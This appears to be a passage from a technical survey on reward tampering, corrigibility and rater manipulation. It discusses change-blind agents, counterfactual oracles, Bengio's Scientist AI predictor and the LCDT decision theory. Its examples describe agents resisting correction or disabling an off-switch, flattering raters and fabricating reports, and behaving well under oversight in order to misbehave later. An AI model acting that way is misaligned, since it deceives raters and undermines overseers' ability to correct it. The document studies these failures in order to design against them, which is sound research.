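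An agent with no incentive to influence its reward function also has no reason to seek correction. The change-blind agent succeeds here because the user stands next to its starting position, on the way to everything else. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would keep gathering rocks. It also has no reason to protect a good reward function from accidents, so if its shortest route crossed a parameter tile, it would cross the tile and then pursue the resulting function. Everitt and colleagues therefore say the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

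*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, reports an experiment in a similar world, where the reward function starts out correct but the agent can change it by pushing a word. There are more rocks than diamonds, so a standard agent learned to push the word and collect rocks. The alternative agent learns one value function for rocks and another for diamonds, and follows whichever the current reward function selects. It collected less reward than the standard agent but did much better at gathering diamonds, though an accidental push could still switch it to collecting rocks.

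Whether an agent is change-aware or change-blind may also depend on its learning algorithm. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) analysed agents whose actions an outside party sometimes overrides. Q-learning ignores the overrides because it values an action by assuming that the best available actions will follow it. Sarsa learns from the actions that actually follow, so it takes the overrides into account. But one way of extending Sarsa to this setting gives the same result as Q-learning, while another, according to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), produces an agent that tries to disable its off-switch. A developer could therefore make an agent resist correction through a seemingly minor implementation choice.

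### Paying the agent as if it had refused

Hudson proposes a different way to get an agent to accept corrections. In his example, an agent heading for a target has to cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere disables such requests. If the designer forbids the agent from refusing a request, the agent will detour to press the button. If the designer rewards it for accepting, it will go out of its way to trigger requests.

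Hudson first allows the agent to refuse any update at no cost, which makes the detour pointless. He then replaces its reward with

$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q_G(s, a_0) + \delta \cdot \mathbb{1}(i = 1).$$

Here $a_0$ is an action taken while refusing updates, $a_1$ is the same action taken while accepting them, and $Q_G$ is the predicted return under the original goal. The agent maximises only this immediate reward. Suppose going straight to the target while refusing updates is worth 10, the detour is worth 9, and the bonus $\delta$ is 0.1. Going straight while accepting updates then gives a reward of 10.1, more than any other option.

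Hudson proves that this works for any goal that doesn't include its own preservation as an end in itself, and that the agent loses no performance before an update request arrives. The performance result assumes that two agents taking the same action bring about the same outcome even if their goals differ. If blocking updates had no downside for the agent, it would still be as good an option as any other, so the designer has to make sure that blocking has a downside.

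However, the new reward ranks actions just as the original goal did. If the original goal was to earn high ratings and flattery was the best way to earn them, the transformed agent still flatters, though it will accept a correction if someone notices the flattery.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) consider agents that learn a reward function while pursuing it. Such an agent values a plan by how well the plan will score under the reward function the agent ends up learning. Given the complete history $h$ of the agent's actions and observations, a learning process $\rho$ assigns a probability $P(R \mid h, \rho)$ to each possible reward function $R$.

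A process is unriggable if the expected reward function,

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R,$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$ that the agent could follow. The agent then can't push the result in a chosen direction on average.

Being uninfluenceable is a stronger property. It requires a rule $\eta$ that links each possible environment $\mu$ to reward functions in advance, such that

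$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h).$$

The agent's experience then only gives it evidence about which environment it is in, and its actions cannot change which reward function is right for that environment.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and takes the answer as final. A banker's reward function gives 10 and a doctor's gives 1. Whether the process is riggable depends on what the parents would say:

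| What the parents would say | Type of process | Effect of choosing a parent |
|---|---|---|
| The same thing, with either answer equally likely | Uninfluenceable | None |
| Either answer, independently and with equal odds | Unriggable but influenceable | Decides the outcome when they disagree, but leaves the odds equal |
| "Banker" from the mother, "doctor" from the father | Riggable | Decides the career |

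Now suppose that asking the mother costs 1 point in the riggable case. The child still asks her, because that leads to $10 - 1 = 9$, while asking the father leads to 1. But a banker's reward function would give 9 for asking the mother and 10 for asking the father, and a doctor's would give 0 and 1. The child therefore accepts a certain loss of 1 point under both functions to choose between them. Armstrong and colleagues prove that unriggable processes never lead to a certain loss like this, and that every riggable process does under some relabelling of its reward functions.

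They also trained agents in a gridworld version where each step reduces the reward by 0.1 and an agent that hasn't asked anyone gives equal weight to the banker and doctor reward functions. In one test, where both parents would say "doctor", the agent learned to avoid them and go straight for the banker's money, for an expected reward of $10/2 - 0.1 = 4.9$. By the doctor's reward function it earned −0.1, when it could have earned 0.9. This agent avoids its parents because their answer would leave it with a less rewarding goal, whereas the change-aware agent avoids the user to protect its current goal.

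An unriggable process can still be open to manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the reward functions so that it will be rewarded if the other side wins. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is 1/2 whether or not it swaps, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap.

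In rocks and diamonds, the learning process is riggable because the final reward function depends on which tiles the agent visits. That gives a standard agent a reason to tamper but doesn't affect a change-blind agent, which gets no credit for the function it will have later. Armstrong and colleagues warn that any learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Developers who revise their instructions to raters halfway through a project would be running such a process.

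### Learning what the user intended

Everitt and colleagues analyse two designs that make learning uninfluenceable. A direct learner treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact and everything the user says or does as evidence about it. In the gridworld, if it knows the user is trustworthy, it goes to the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds. It ignores sources it knows to be unreliable.

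The agent can't change the intended reward function, so the user's feedback affects its reward only by helping it choose better actions later. Everitt and colleagues prove, again under three assumptions, that the only incentive the agent can have to control the feedback is to make it more informative. This incentive is usually welcome, but it could give the agent a reason to interrogate people by force.

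A direct learner also depends heavily on its prior beliefs and on its likelihood, meaning its model of how feedback relates to what people want. Suppose it thinks rocks and diamonds are equally likely to be the goal, praises rocks to the user, and then hears the user ask for rocks. If it assumes that users state their real wishes 90% of the time, its belief in rocks rises to 90%. If it assumes that praise makes 90% of users ask for rocks whatever they want, its belief stays at 50%. The learner never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn from its own data which assumption is right, and the designer has to supply one. Neither version has a reason to praise rocks to change its own goal, because each expects its belief in rocks to average 50% afterwards, but the first will still be misled whenever it happens to praise them.

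A direct learner can also make the opposite error and fail to learn from a correction that it wrongly judges to be uninformative. Hudson raises a more basic difficulty about the off-switch game, a related model in which an agent accepts shutdown because the request is evidence of what a person wants. The result assumes that the agent already aims to satisfy that person, and how to build such an agent is an open problem.

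The second design, a counterfactual learner, pursues the reward function that people *would* have taught it if it had followed some fixed, safe policy. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent told to maximise the reward function that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now. That agent can write one itself. If it is instead told to maximise the function that someone would have written had nobody switched it on, it gains nothing by writing its own.

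In the gridworld, the safe policy is to go to the user and stay there. Once the agent has learned how the user makes corrections, it can predict that this policy would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. Everitt and colleagues prove that, under the same three assumptions as for the change-aware agent, the only control incentive this agent can have over the actual reward function is to make that function more informative about the counterfactual one.

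The designer doesn't need to specify a likelihood here, as long as people form their judgements in a stable way that the agent can learn and apply to the imagined case. But the choice of safe policy determines whose judgement counts. In Armstrong and colleagues' experiments, the safe policy was to walk to the mother, which made her answer correct by definition. When the parents answered independently, the ordinary agent asked the father because he was closer. Its expected reward was 5.2 points, but it earned only 2.45 by the mother's standard, while the counterfactual agent earned 5.0.

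A counterfactual learner can also ignore a correction that people would not have made under the safe policy. Suppose the safe policy is to write plain reports, and the agent invents a format that exposes private data. If a rater objects, the agent may ignore the objection because plain reports would never have prompted it.

Everitt and colleagues suggest combining these designs with the change-blind one. The agent would learn its reward function through an uninfluenceable process but ignore the possibility of someone replacing that process. It could then plan for several possible goals without resisting a change to how it learns. If the learning went wrong, the user could replace the process with one that always returns the current reward function.

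### Where the assumptions fail for human raters

The proofs make three assumptions. The reward function or, for a direct learner, the user's feedback must be private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. It must also be uninformative about how the world works. Finally, rewards must be state-based, meaning the reward for a time step depends on the state at that step and not on the reward function or feedback the agent has by then.

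| Agent | Private | Uninformative | State-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change-aware | Required | Required | Required |
| Change-blind | Required | Not required | Required |
| Direct learner | Required | Required | Required |
| Counterfactual learner | Required | Required | Required |

Privacy fails if raters know the agent's reward function and react to it. Raters who read that a model earns reward for honesty might check its claims less carefully. Even a change-blind agent could then gain by altering the function, because the alteration itself would change how people treat the agent. Everitt and colleagues give a similar example of an agent that changes its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate.

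Corrections from human raters are usually informative. A rater who marks down a medical summary for omitting a drug interaction reveals a fact about the drug as well as a preference about summaries. A change-aware agent might therefore provoke corrections to obtain facts that help with its current goal. A change-blind agent has no such reason to provoke them, as long as it assumes, when planning, that it won't see later reward functions.

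The state-based assumption is hardest to defend when the aim is to please people. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models people whose reward functions change over time and respond to what the AI does, so the same event can be worth different amounts to the same person at different times. Suppose an agent's current reward function is to satisfy the user by whatever standards the user holds at the time. A user who has come to love rocks is easier to satisfy, so the agent has a reason to encourage that taste. A direct learner also no longer has a single intended reward function to learn. Everitt and colleagues restrict their analysis to a fixed intended task.

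Even when all three assumptions hold, the proofs for these four agents cover only the reward function, not its input. In another version of the gridworld, the agent sees only four nearby tiles and can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera. The reward function never changes, but it counts the pictures as diamonds. Similarly, if the reward function is "score whatever the rater reports", an agent that flatters the rater changes the input and leaves the function intact. Judging the future by the current reward function gives that agent no reason to stop flattering the rater.

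Everitt and colleagues mainly propose basing reward on what the agent believes about the world instead of on what it observes. An agent that has covered its lens with pictures can still believe that the goal area is empty. They prove that an agent rewarded this way has no incentive to corrupt its beliefs if the reward function is fixed, the belief-forming model is private, and the agent plans as if its way of forming beliefs will never change. The agent must sometimes observe real progress on the task, or nothing will make its beliefs track that progress. The reward function must also interpret those beliefs correctly, since otherwise the agent could earn reward by entering belief states that the function misinterprets.

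## Training in which a prediction's effects never count

The designs described so far reward an agent for some effects of its actions and try to exclude the rest. A stricter proposal lets people read a system's predictions and act on them, but keeps all the resulting effects out of the training signal. The system then gains nothing by influencing its readers. However, developers can't use ratings as rewards, since a rating is itself an effect of the prediction.

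### An oracle that earns reward only for hidden answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, worked out an early version for an oracle, an AI system that does nothing but answer questions. In most episodes, the oracle shuts down with zero reward, and only then do people see its answer. Occasionally, at random, the answer stays hidden from everyone. An automated scorer waits for the real outcome and compares it with the answer. The reward is

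$$R = I_E\, S(F, o),$$

where $F$ is the quantity to forecast, $o$ is the answer, and $I_E$ is 1 if the answer is hidden and 0 otherwise. $S$ is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the expected value of $F$. One such rule is $-(F-o)^2$. The oracle's best answer is therefore $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$, the value to expect if nobody reads it.

In their example, forecasts affect company profits. One company earns 6 if the oracle's forecast stays hidden. If investors see the forecast, the company earns 70% of 6 plus 60% of the forecast. A forecast of 10.5 would be exactly right if investors saw it, because $4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5$.

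| Forecast | Profit if published | Score against that profit | Profit if hidden | Score against that profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.8 | −3.24 | 6 | 0 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 | 6 | −20.25 |

An oracle scored on published forecasts would announce 10.5 and make it true, but the counterfactual oracle announces 6. If one answer in a hundred is hidden, announcing 10.5 instead of 6 lowers its average score by about 0.2 points. The other ninety-nine answers can't make up the loss because they always score 0.

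Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network on 26 such companies. Its error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. Under their formula, if a forecast correctly gives the profit a company would earn with the forecast hidden, publishing it makes the company earn 30% more than that. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that such answers describe a world in which nobody reads them, which any reader knows is not the actual world.

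With random hiding, the scorer directly observes the world without the answer. This is an advantage over the path-specific objective, which depends on quantities that experiments often can't identify. But a rater can't judge an answer that nobody sees, so the method only suits questions that a machine can check later. For example, asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if someone tests the treatment whenever the answer is hidden. The scorer must also be impossible to manipulate. And nobody may put the question to a second oracle after the first one's answer is hidden, because the first oracle might then forecast a world in which people read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant that hides answers only in the model that the oracle plans with, so real answers can stay visible.

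### A predictor trained on a fixed record

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor whose answers people can see but whose training excludes their reactions. The paper develops Scientist AI, a design that *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed as an alternative to AI agents. Yoshua Bengio told the 80,000 Hours podcast that making an AI honest requires changing only the training objective and how developers process the data.

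At the centre of the design is a predictor that estimates the probability of a statement $y$ given a context $x$. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n),$$

where $D_n$ is a fixed dataset of $n$ records and $P_0$ is a prior that favours simple causal models of the world. If people react to a prediction, their reactions don't enter $D_n$ or the score during that training run. The predictor still learns to forecast what its own published answers would cause. It scores well by matching the posterior on such questions, whichever outcome the posterior favours.

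A fixed dataset does not by itself prevent sycophancy, because a model that imitates human text can learn flattery from it. The design therefore sorts every record into two kinds. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation, or a proven statement. Everything else is a communication act, which records that a named source said something at a certain time and place. For example, "the Flat Earth Society stated that the Earth accelerates upward" is recorded as a fact about what the Society said, which leaves open whether the claim is true.

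Suppose half of all products are safe, and companies describe 95% of the safe ones and 80% of the unsafe ones as safe. A company's claim that its product is safe then raises the probability that it is safe from 50% to only 54%. A system that imitated company statements would call the product safe.

Developers could record ratings the same way, treating "This rater preferred answer A" as an observation that either quality or flattery might explain. The direct learner described earlier had the same task, but it couldn't tell from its own data how far to trust people's feedback. To address this, Bengio and colleagues require the system to consider the truth of $x$ as a possible cause whenever someone claims $x$. They also expect that a single fact that accounts for many claims and measurements will usually beat a separate explanation for each.

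That expectation is reasonable for claims about physics, where there are plenty of measurements. It is less reasonable for the quality of an essay, where nearly all the evidence is people's opinions. If all raters are swayed by flattery, its effect on their opinions could look just like quality. Bengio and colleagues present the expectation as a premise to test in any real system. They also limit their accuracy claims to statements that are definitely true or false, which may exclude much of what raters judge.

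### A formal test for steering

Bengio and colleagues first state their central rule informally. The objective, the update rule and the choice of checkpoint (a saved version of the model) must not favour a predictor because of what its answers cause, or what anyone expects or wants them to cause.

Accuracy alone would not stop a predictor from steering outcomes, as one of their examples shows. A marker moves one step left or right along a number line. If the published probability of a move right is anywhere from 1/4 to 3/4, that becomes the true probability, so any forecast in that range is correct. A predictor could therefore steer the marker towards position 5 by forecasting 3/4 whenever the marker is below 5 and 1/4 whenever it is above.

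To rule out such steering, they consider every way $\sigma$ of rearranging possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. Write $\sigma Q$ for the predictor $Q$ with its questions relabelled to match, so that $(\sigma Q)(y \mid x) = Q(\sigma y \mid \sigma x)$. An objective $J$ is consequence-invariant if

$$J(Q) = J(\sigma Q)$$

for every $\sigma$. A training process is consequence-invariant if the relabelling leaves the probability of every training step unchanged:

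$$\Pr(Q \to Q') = \Pr(\sigma Q \to \sigma Q'),$$

where $Q \to Q'$ is a step that turns predictor $Q$ into predictor $Q'$.

An objective fails the test if it gives a higher score to one of two equally likely futures, because swapping the futures would change which predictor scores higher.

In the marker example, one rearrangement swaps left and right. If this swap leaves a predictor unchanged, the predictor must lean in opposite directions at 3 and −3. It therefore can't herd the marker to 5, which requires leaning right at both positions. But it can herd the marker to 0 by leaning left at 3 and right at −3. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this exception. They add that the test gives no protection where the past already determines the future, and that its strength elsewhere depends on how many suitable symmetries the world has, which they don't analyse.

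They prove that the posterior itself is consequence-invariant. The requirement applies only to the objective and the training process, because a half-trained predictor's errors will be lopsided by chance. They argue that an objective that rewards preferred outcomes violates both the formal definition and the informal rule, but leave the exact relationship between the two to future work.

### Bounding the chance of a dangerous predictor

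Removing the reward for steering doesn't guarantee that training never produces a predictor that steers. The main theorem bounds the probability that it does. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if releasing its answers through a safety filter would raise the log-odds of a named harmful event by more than a chosen threshold, compared with releasing nothing. The posterior supplies the probabilities for this comparison. At every training step,

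$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialised predictors are grouped by similar training loss. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training increases that share within a group. If at most one predictor in a million is dangerous in each group and training multiplies the share by no more than 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in 1,000.

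The theorem assumes that a finite $C_{\text{bad}}$ exists and that training never reaches kinds of predictor that had no chance of appearing at the start. With these assumptions, the proof takes a few lines of algebra. Showing that the two numbers are small is harder. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are but don't prove it, and they say that neither can be computed directly in practice. The safety case also requires that a predictor matching the posterior exactly be safe behind the filter.

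Their argument for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a filter for a mental-health chatbot would have to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 users to cause such harm. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, only one predictor in $10^{20000}$ would make all 10,000.

However, errors within one neural network are unlikely to be independent. If 1% of predictors had learned that praise never harms a vulnerable user, and this single mistake led to all 10,000 approvals, the dangerous share would be 1%. Bengio and colleagues call their figure illustrative and note that the theorem doesn't assume independence. They also concede that dangerous predictors could be much more common if predictors often make the relevant errors and those errors barely increase training loss.

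The bound also doesn't cover ordinary flattery, because a single flattering answer requires no coordination. To guard against flattery, the design relies on giving no reward for pleasing people and on separating claims from facts.

### Goals that arise inside the predictor

A trained system can learn goals that differ from its objective, so a predictor might develop a goal even if training never rewarded it for having one. Bengio and colleagues reply that a predictor that matched the posterior exactly would have no such goal. It could represent a scheming agent as one explanation of the data without scheming itself, just as a historian can describe a liar's plans. In a predictor that doesn't yet match the posterior, a hidden goal would have to keep producing coordinated errors, and the bound is meant to show that this is rare.

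They also rely on the predictor's explanations. A second component, the Explainer, proposes natural-language statements that might account for an observation, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is. Auditors could search these statements for signs of a hidden agent. But the predictor's network might contain information that never appears in words. This is part of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting a model to report what it represents internally. Bengio and colleagues say they have only partly solved it. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the same programme, Bengio (2025) accepted that the system might withhold knowledge but argued that people could trust its confident answers.

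$R_{\text{shell}}$ describes predictors before training, and the argument that it is small depends on starting from something close to random, so the design doesn't begin with a pretrained language model. If a company started from an existing chatbot to save money, a far larger share of its initial predictors could already flatter people, which would make the theorem's guarantee much weaker.

### Developers who keep the models people like

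Developers can restore the incentive without changing the training code if they choose between trained models by user preference. Suppose a company trains ten versions of a predictor with equal training loss, and each has a 10% chance of having learned to slant its answers to please people. If the company picks a version at random, the chance that it slants its answers is 10%. If the company tries all ten on users and keeps their favourite, the chance rises to about 65%, assuming users always prefer a version that slants its answers to one that doesn't.

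Choosing the version that proves most accurate after release has a similar problem. In the marker example, a predictor that always forecasts 1/2 has an average log loss of 1 bit per step. One that always forecasts either 3/4 or 1/4 has a loss of 0.81 bits, because its forecasts make the marker's movements easier to predict. A developer who kept the more accurate version would therefore be selecting for influence over the marker.

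Bengio and colleagues forbid both kinds of choice. They require developers to choose checkpoints using measurements computed from the fixed dataset. Developers may add later observations to a larger dataset for a new training run, but only as ordinary records. The earlier predictor is not rewarded for influencing those records.

This kind of training closes the most direct route to manipulation, but developers still make other choices that shape the model. A company might notice that customers leave after blunt answers and adjust its data or prior until they come back. Each adjustment could look technical, but together they would select for pleasing answers. Bengio and colleagues require a neutral prior and neutral data, but their analysis doesn't cover developers who deliberately engineer either one. Customers also choose between companies, and no rule about training can prevent that.

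Such selection is much weaker than reinforcement learning on ratings. A choice among ten versions carries at most 3.3 bits of information about what users like, while a reinforcement learning run can draw on many thousands of scored answers. But selection can happen without anyone intending it, and its effects can build up over many releases.

### The predictor inside an agent

Many users want a system that acts, so the full design surrounds the predictor with a scaffold, code that pursues an assigned goal. For example, the scaffold might propose installing a software patch (Lu and Bengio 2026, in *AI Safety*). The predictor estimates the chances that the patch will fix the fault, interrupt a service or open a new security hole, and explicit rules determine whether the installation goes ahead.

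Lu and Bengio claim that consequence-invariant training removes the predictor's incentives to manipulate people, but this claim does not extend to the rest of the system. The scaffold may call on a separate agent trained on ratings, which would still have a control incentive over its raters. That agent could also benefit from finding manipulative messages that the predictor wrongly passes. If the predictor wrongly passed one manipulative message in 1,000 and the agent tried 1,000 independent variants, at least one would get through about 63% of the time.

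Bengio and colleagues' guarantee does not cover adversarial inputs or the safety of agentic scaffolds. They recommend putting goals in code that people can audit, and say that any learned component that selects tools should be judged only by whether it improves predictions. Lu and Bengio would add independent checks, monitoring and limits on what the agent can access. According to Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, newer research extends the design, and Bengio believes the predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Wiblin also reports that critics doubt the approach would be technically solid in practice or ready in time.

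Small effects can also accumulate. The filter checks one answer at a time and withholds it if the predicted rise in the log-odds of harm reaches a limit. If the effects added up, five hundred answers that each raised the log-odds by 0.01 would turn a 0.1% risk into a risk of about 13%. Bengio and colleagues say that anyone deploying the filter in practice would have to establish how the risks of individual answers combine.

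When several predictions would each be self-fulfilling, the scaffold must also choose which one to report. Heitzig imagines a founder who asks for her startup's chance of success, when announcing 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would make that number true. Bengio and colleagues would let the scaffold choose by written, audited criteria, such as the lowest predicted harm. Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to exploit any freedom to choose. He proposes a fixed rule that reports a range from the chance of success with no announcement to the number at which repeated announcements would settle. If the chance with no announcement is 0.4, the range is 0.1 to 0.4, provided that the reaction to a range always falls within the reactions to its individual values.

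The rule takes the decision away from the system but leaves out the optimistic answers. Heitzig also offers a version that covers all the self-fulfilling values, but its answer is a range from 0.1 to 0.9, which is too wide to help the founder much.

### Requirements that still need algorithms

Much of the design consists of conditions that a future system would have to meet:

| Part | What the paper specifies | What developers still need |
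|---|---|---|
| Separating claims from facts | Properties that the processed data must have | A complete algorithm for processing the data |
| Training objective | The posterior must be its only minimum | An efficient way to approximate the posterior |
| Consequence-invariant training | A formal symmetry and a candidate method | A proof that the method has the symmetry |
| Safety filter | A limit on the added risk from each answer | A way to control the risk from a long series of answers |

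The candidate method splits the objective into two parts. The first fits the predictor's beliefs about the past to the data. The second trains the predictor's forecasts to follow from those beliefs, and blocks any gradient that would let errors about the future alter beliefs about the past. Developers could program such a block with standard tools, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to certify the formal symmetry by observing a finished model's behaviour.

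They suggest fine-tuning an existing language model on the new objective and the sorted data to see whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately, although the full design would not start from such a model. They also describe how researchers could challenge the bound by training many predictors, grouping them by loss and searching each group for dangerous ones. Finding many in one group would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, but finding none would not prove it.

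## Why an agent with no incentive can still influence its raters

The formal results so far show when an agent gains nothing by influencing the people who rate it, but the agent can still influence them through work it does for other reasons. The results also rest on three disputable assumptions: that designers can distinguish between what a rater has learned and how the agent has swayed them, that someone has decided which version of the rater should count, and that the trained agent pursues its objective.

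### Good work that sways the rater anyway

Suppose the agent in the running example can also write an engaging report. Its quality is 7, and the rater enjoys it so much that leniency rises to 5.

| Report | Work quality | Actual leniency | Rating | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Flattering | 4 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Engaging | 7 | 5 | 12 | 7 |

The path-specific agent, which scores every report as if leniency were 0, picks the engaging report for its quality. That report still makes the rater as lenient as flattery would have. An agent that maximised ratings would pick the same report, so here the new objective makes no difference to the rater.

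The rater gets the best report available. But a rater who has come to like the agent may check its next report less carefully, and the path-specific agent can then cut corners, as it could with a tired rater.

Because of side effects like this, a path-specific objective is safe only if the delicate state is stable. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet. They also give an example from computer security, where making users type out a full command before deleting their files prevents accidents but doesn't stop an attacker, while a secret password guards against both. A path-specific objective removes the agent's motive to attack, so it suits states that withstand accidents but not attacks.

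They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves and others push them in many directions. A rater's standards may be easier to shift, because someone who reads one model's answers all day has few opposing influences on those standards.

Nobody has a general way to prove that a state is stable, though researchers can prove that one is unstable by finding ordinary behaviour that harms it. But if deliberate action can harm a state, then at least that behaviour harms it, so stability is a matter of degree and designers have to measure it. In Farquhar and colleagues' own simulation of a recommender system, users' preferences drifted even when the recommendations were random.

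The risk is greater when the harmful effect tends to accompany whatever earns reward. Farquhar and colleagues credit this point to Armstrong and Gorman, who argued in 2021 that an agent with no incentive to influence a delicate state may still do so systematically if that state and the reward carry information about each other. For example, the content a user finds most interesting may also be the most likely to radicalise them.

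Suppose half of the reports an agent could write would make the rater more lenient. Of these, 40% are excellent, compared with 10% of the rest. So 20% of all reports are excellent and sway the rater, and another 5% are excellent but don't. An agent that picks a report at random sways the rater half the time, while one that picks at random from the excellent reports does so 80% of the time. An agent that gets better at finding excellent reports will therefore sway its raters more often, even though its objective ignores their leniency.

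Whether this counts as an incentive depends on the definition. The agent has no control incentive over leniency in Everitt and colleagues' sense. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Micah Carroll and colleagues say an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy changes how a person's judgements develop, compared with what would happen if the AI did nothing. By this broader definition, the agent does have an incentive to sway the rater, because the engaging report is its only optimal choice. The broader definition also counts influence that the agent would not aim for but that would result if training succeeded.

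A designer could forbid every report that changes the rater. The agent would then write the plain report, which is one point lower in quality. But that rule would also forbid reports that correct the rater's mistaken beliefs, and people usually read reports to learn something.

### The feedback channel also carries information

The running example makes the designer's job easy, because quality affects the rating without passing through the rater's mind. Real raters can score only the quality they perceive:

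```
action → work quality → rater's belief about quality → reward
action → rater's belief about quality → reward
```

Both routes work by changing the rater's belief. If the designer treats that belief as delicate and holds it at the value it would have after the plain report, every report scores 6. The learning algorithm then has no basis for favouring one report over another, and the agent learns nothing. Good work earns reward only by improving the rater's belief, so an objective that excludes changes in that belief also excludes the effect of good work.

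The designer therefore has to hold only part of the rater's state fixed. Suppose the rating is perceived quality plus leniency, and the agent can also write a fabricated report. Its true quality is 3, but the invented results make it look like an 8. The agent's choice now depends on what the objective leaves out:

| What the objective ignores | Plain | Flattering | Fabricated | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
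| Nothing | 6 | 9 | 8 | Flattering |
| Changes in leniency | 6 | 4 | 8 | Fabricated |
| Changes in leniency and perceived quality | 6 | 6 | 6 | No preference |
| Changes in leniency and the effect of misleading presentation | 6 | 4 | 3 | Plain |

Ignoring leniency stops the flattery but not the deception. The last row gives the right answer by letting the rater's belief respond to the quality of the work but not to how the agent presents it, which means deleting the direct arrow from the action to the belief on the graph. To calculate the score, however, the designer must know what the rater would have thought of the fabricated work if the agent had presented it honestly, and a designer who could work that out for every report would have little need for a rater.

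Partial versions are more practical. A developer can test the agent's program automatically and show raters the results instead of the agent's description of its work. A developer can also hold raters' values fixed while letting each answer change their beliefs about it, roughly as Everitt and colleagues do with a separately trained model of user preferences. *MONA* ignores an action's effects on later rewards but keeps its effect on immediate approval. Under these last two approaches, the agent can still mislead a rater about the answer being rated.

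An agent with unlimited power over raters would also make their ratings uninformative. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, 2022) considers two people who each have an AI assistant that learns its goal by watching them. One assistant can poison the other assistant's user, who then gives no feedback. Ward proves that if a manipulator can make people behave in any way, and its choice of behaviour doesn't depend on what they want, then their behaviour reveals nothing about their preferences. This holds even if no manipulation takes place, as long as an observer can't tell whether it did.

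As a remedy, Ward proposes having each assistant assume that all people want similar things. The other person's free choices then help the assistant learn its own goal, which gives it a reason to observe that person instead of manipulating them. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment that this protection is temporary, because an agent that has learned all it can about its goal no longer needs information from that person's choices. Ward agreed and suggested keeping agents uncertain for longer, for example by modelling preferences as changing over time.

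### An agent that assumes it can't affect anyone

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (Hubinger and Shimi, 2021) proposes a more drastic change to how the agent reasons about other agents. It modifies causal decision theory, which recommends the action with the best expected consequences. In the "lonely" version, the agent assumes that its action can't affect any other agent's decision or any of its own future decisions.

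Let $H$ be a rater's decision and $a$ the agent's action. When the agent predicts $H$, it replaces $P(H \mid do(a))$ with

$$\sum_{a'} P_0(a')\, P(H \mid do(a')),$$

where $P_0$ is a fixed guess about its own behaviour. If it guesses that it is equally likely to write the plain report or the flattering one, it expects a rating of 7.5 whichever it writes.

Hubinger and Shimi test the rule on several small problems. In one, an agent can't tell whether it is in training, where an overseer watches it, or in use, where nobody does. Misbehaving earns 1 in training and 4 in use, and ends the game in both cases. An agent that thinks ahead may behave well for a while so that it can misbehave later. An LCDT agent doesn't believe its conduct affects the overseer, so it has no reason to wait and misbehaves at once. Hubinger and Shimi count this as a success because developers then see the bad behaviour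 during training.

The rule fails when a person supplies the approval. An LCDT agent ignores its effect on that person, so it has no preference between its possible answers. Hubinger and Shimi concede that such an agent couldn't ask someone to open a door. A commenter on the post added that the agent would stop responding to rewards given by humans. The commenter thought LCDT was more promising when a sensor or software supplies the reward and people are bystanders, because the agent would have less reason to deceive them. Hubinger and Shimi mainly have in mind agents that simulate what people would say, which don't need to influence anyone.

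The protection also depends on which parts of the agent's world model are labeled "agent". If the model represents a rater as a mechanism without that label, the agent can still plan to deceive the rater. The rule also covers only the rater's decision, not what happens to it afterwards. An LCDT agent with no incentive to persuade a rater could therefore still have an incentive to alter the file that stores the rating.

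### Which version of the rater should count

Someone has to choose the default that a path-specific objective uses. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any general rule about whose judgement should count will suit every case. In their model, a person's reward function depends on their cognitive state, meaning anything that affects their judgement, such as preferences, beliefs and mood.

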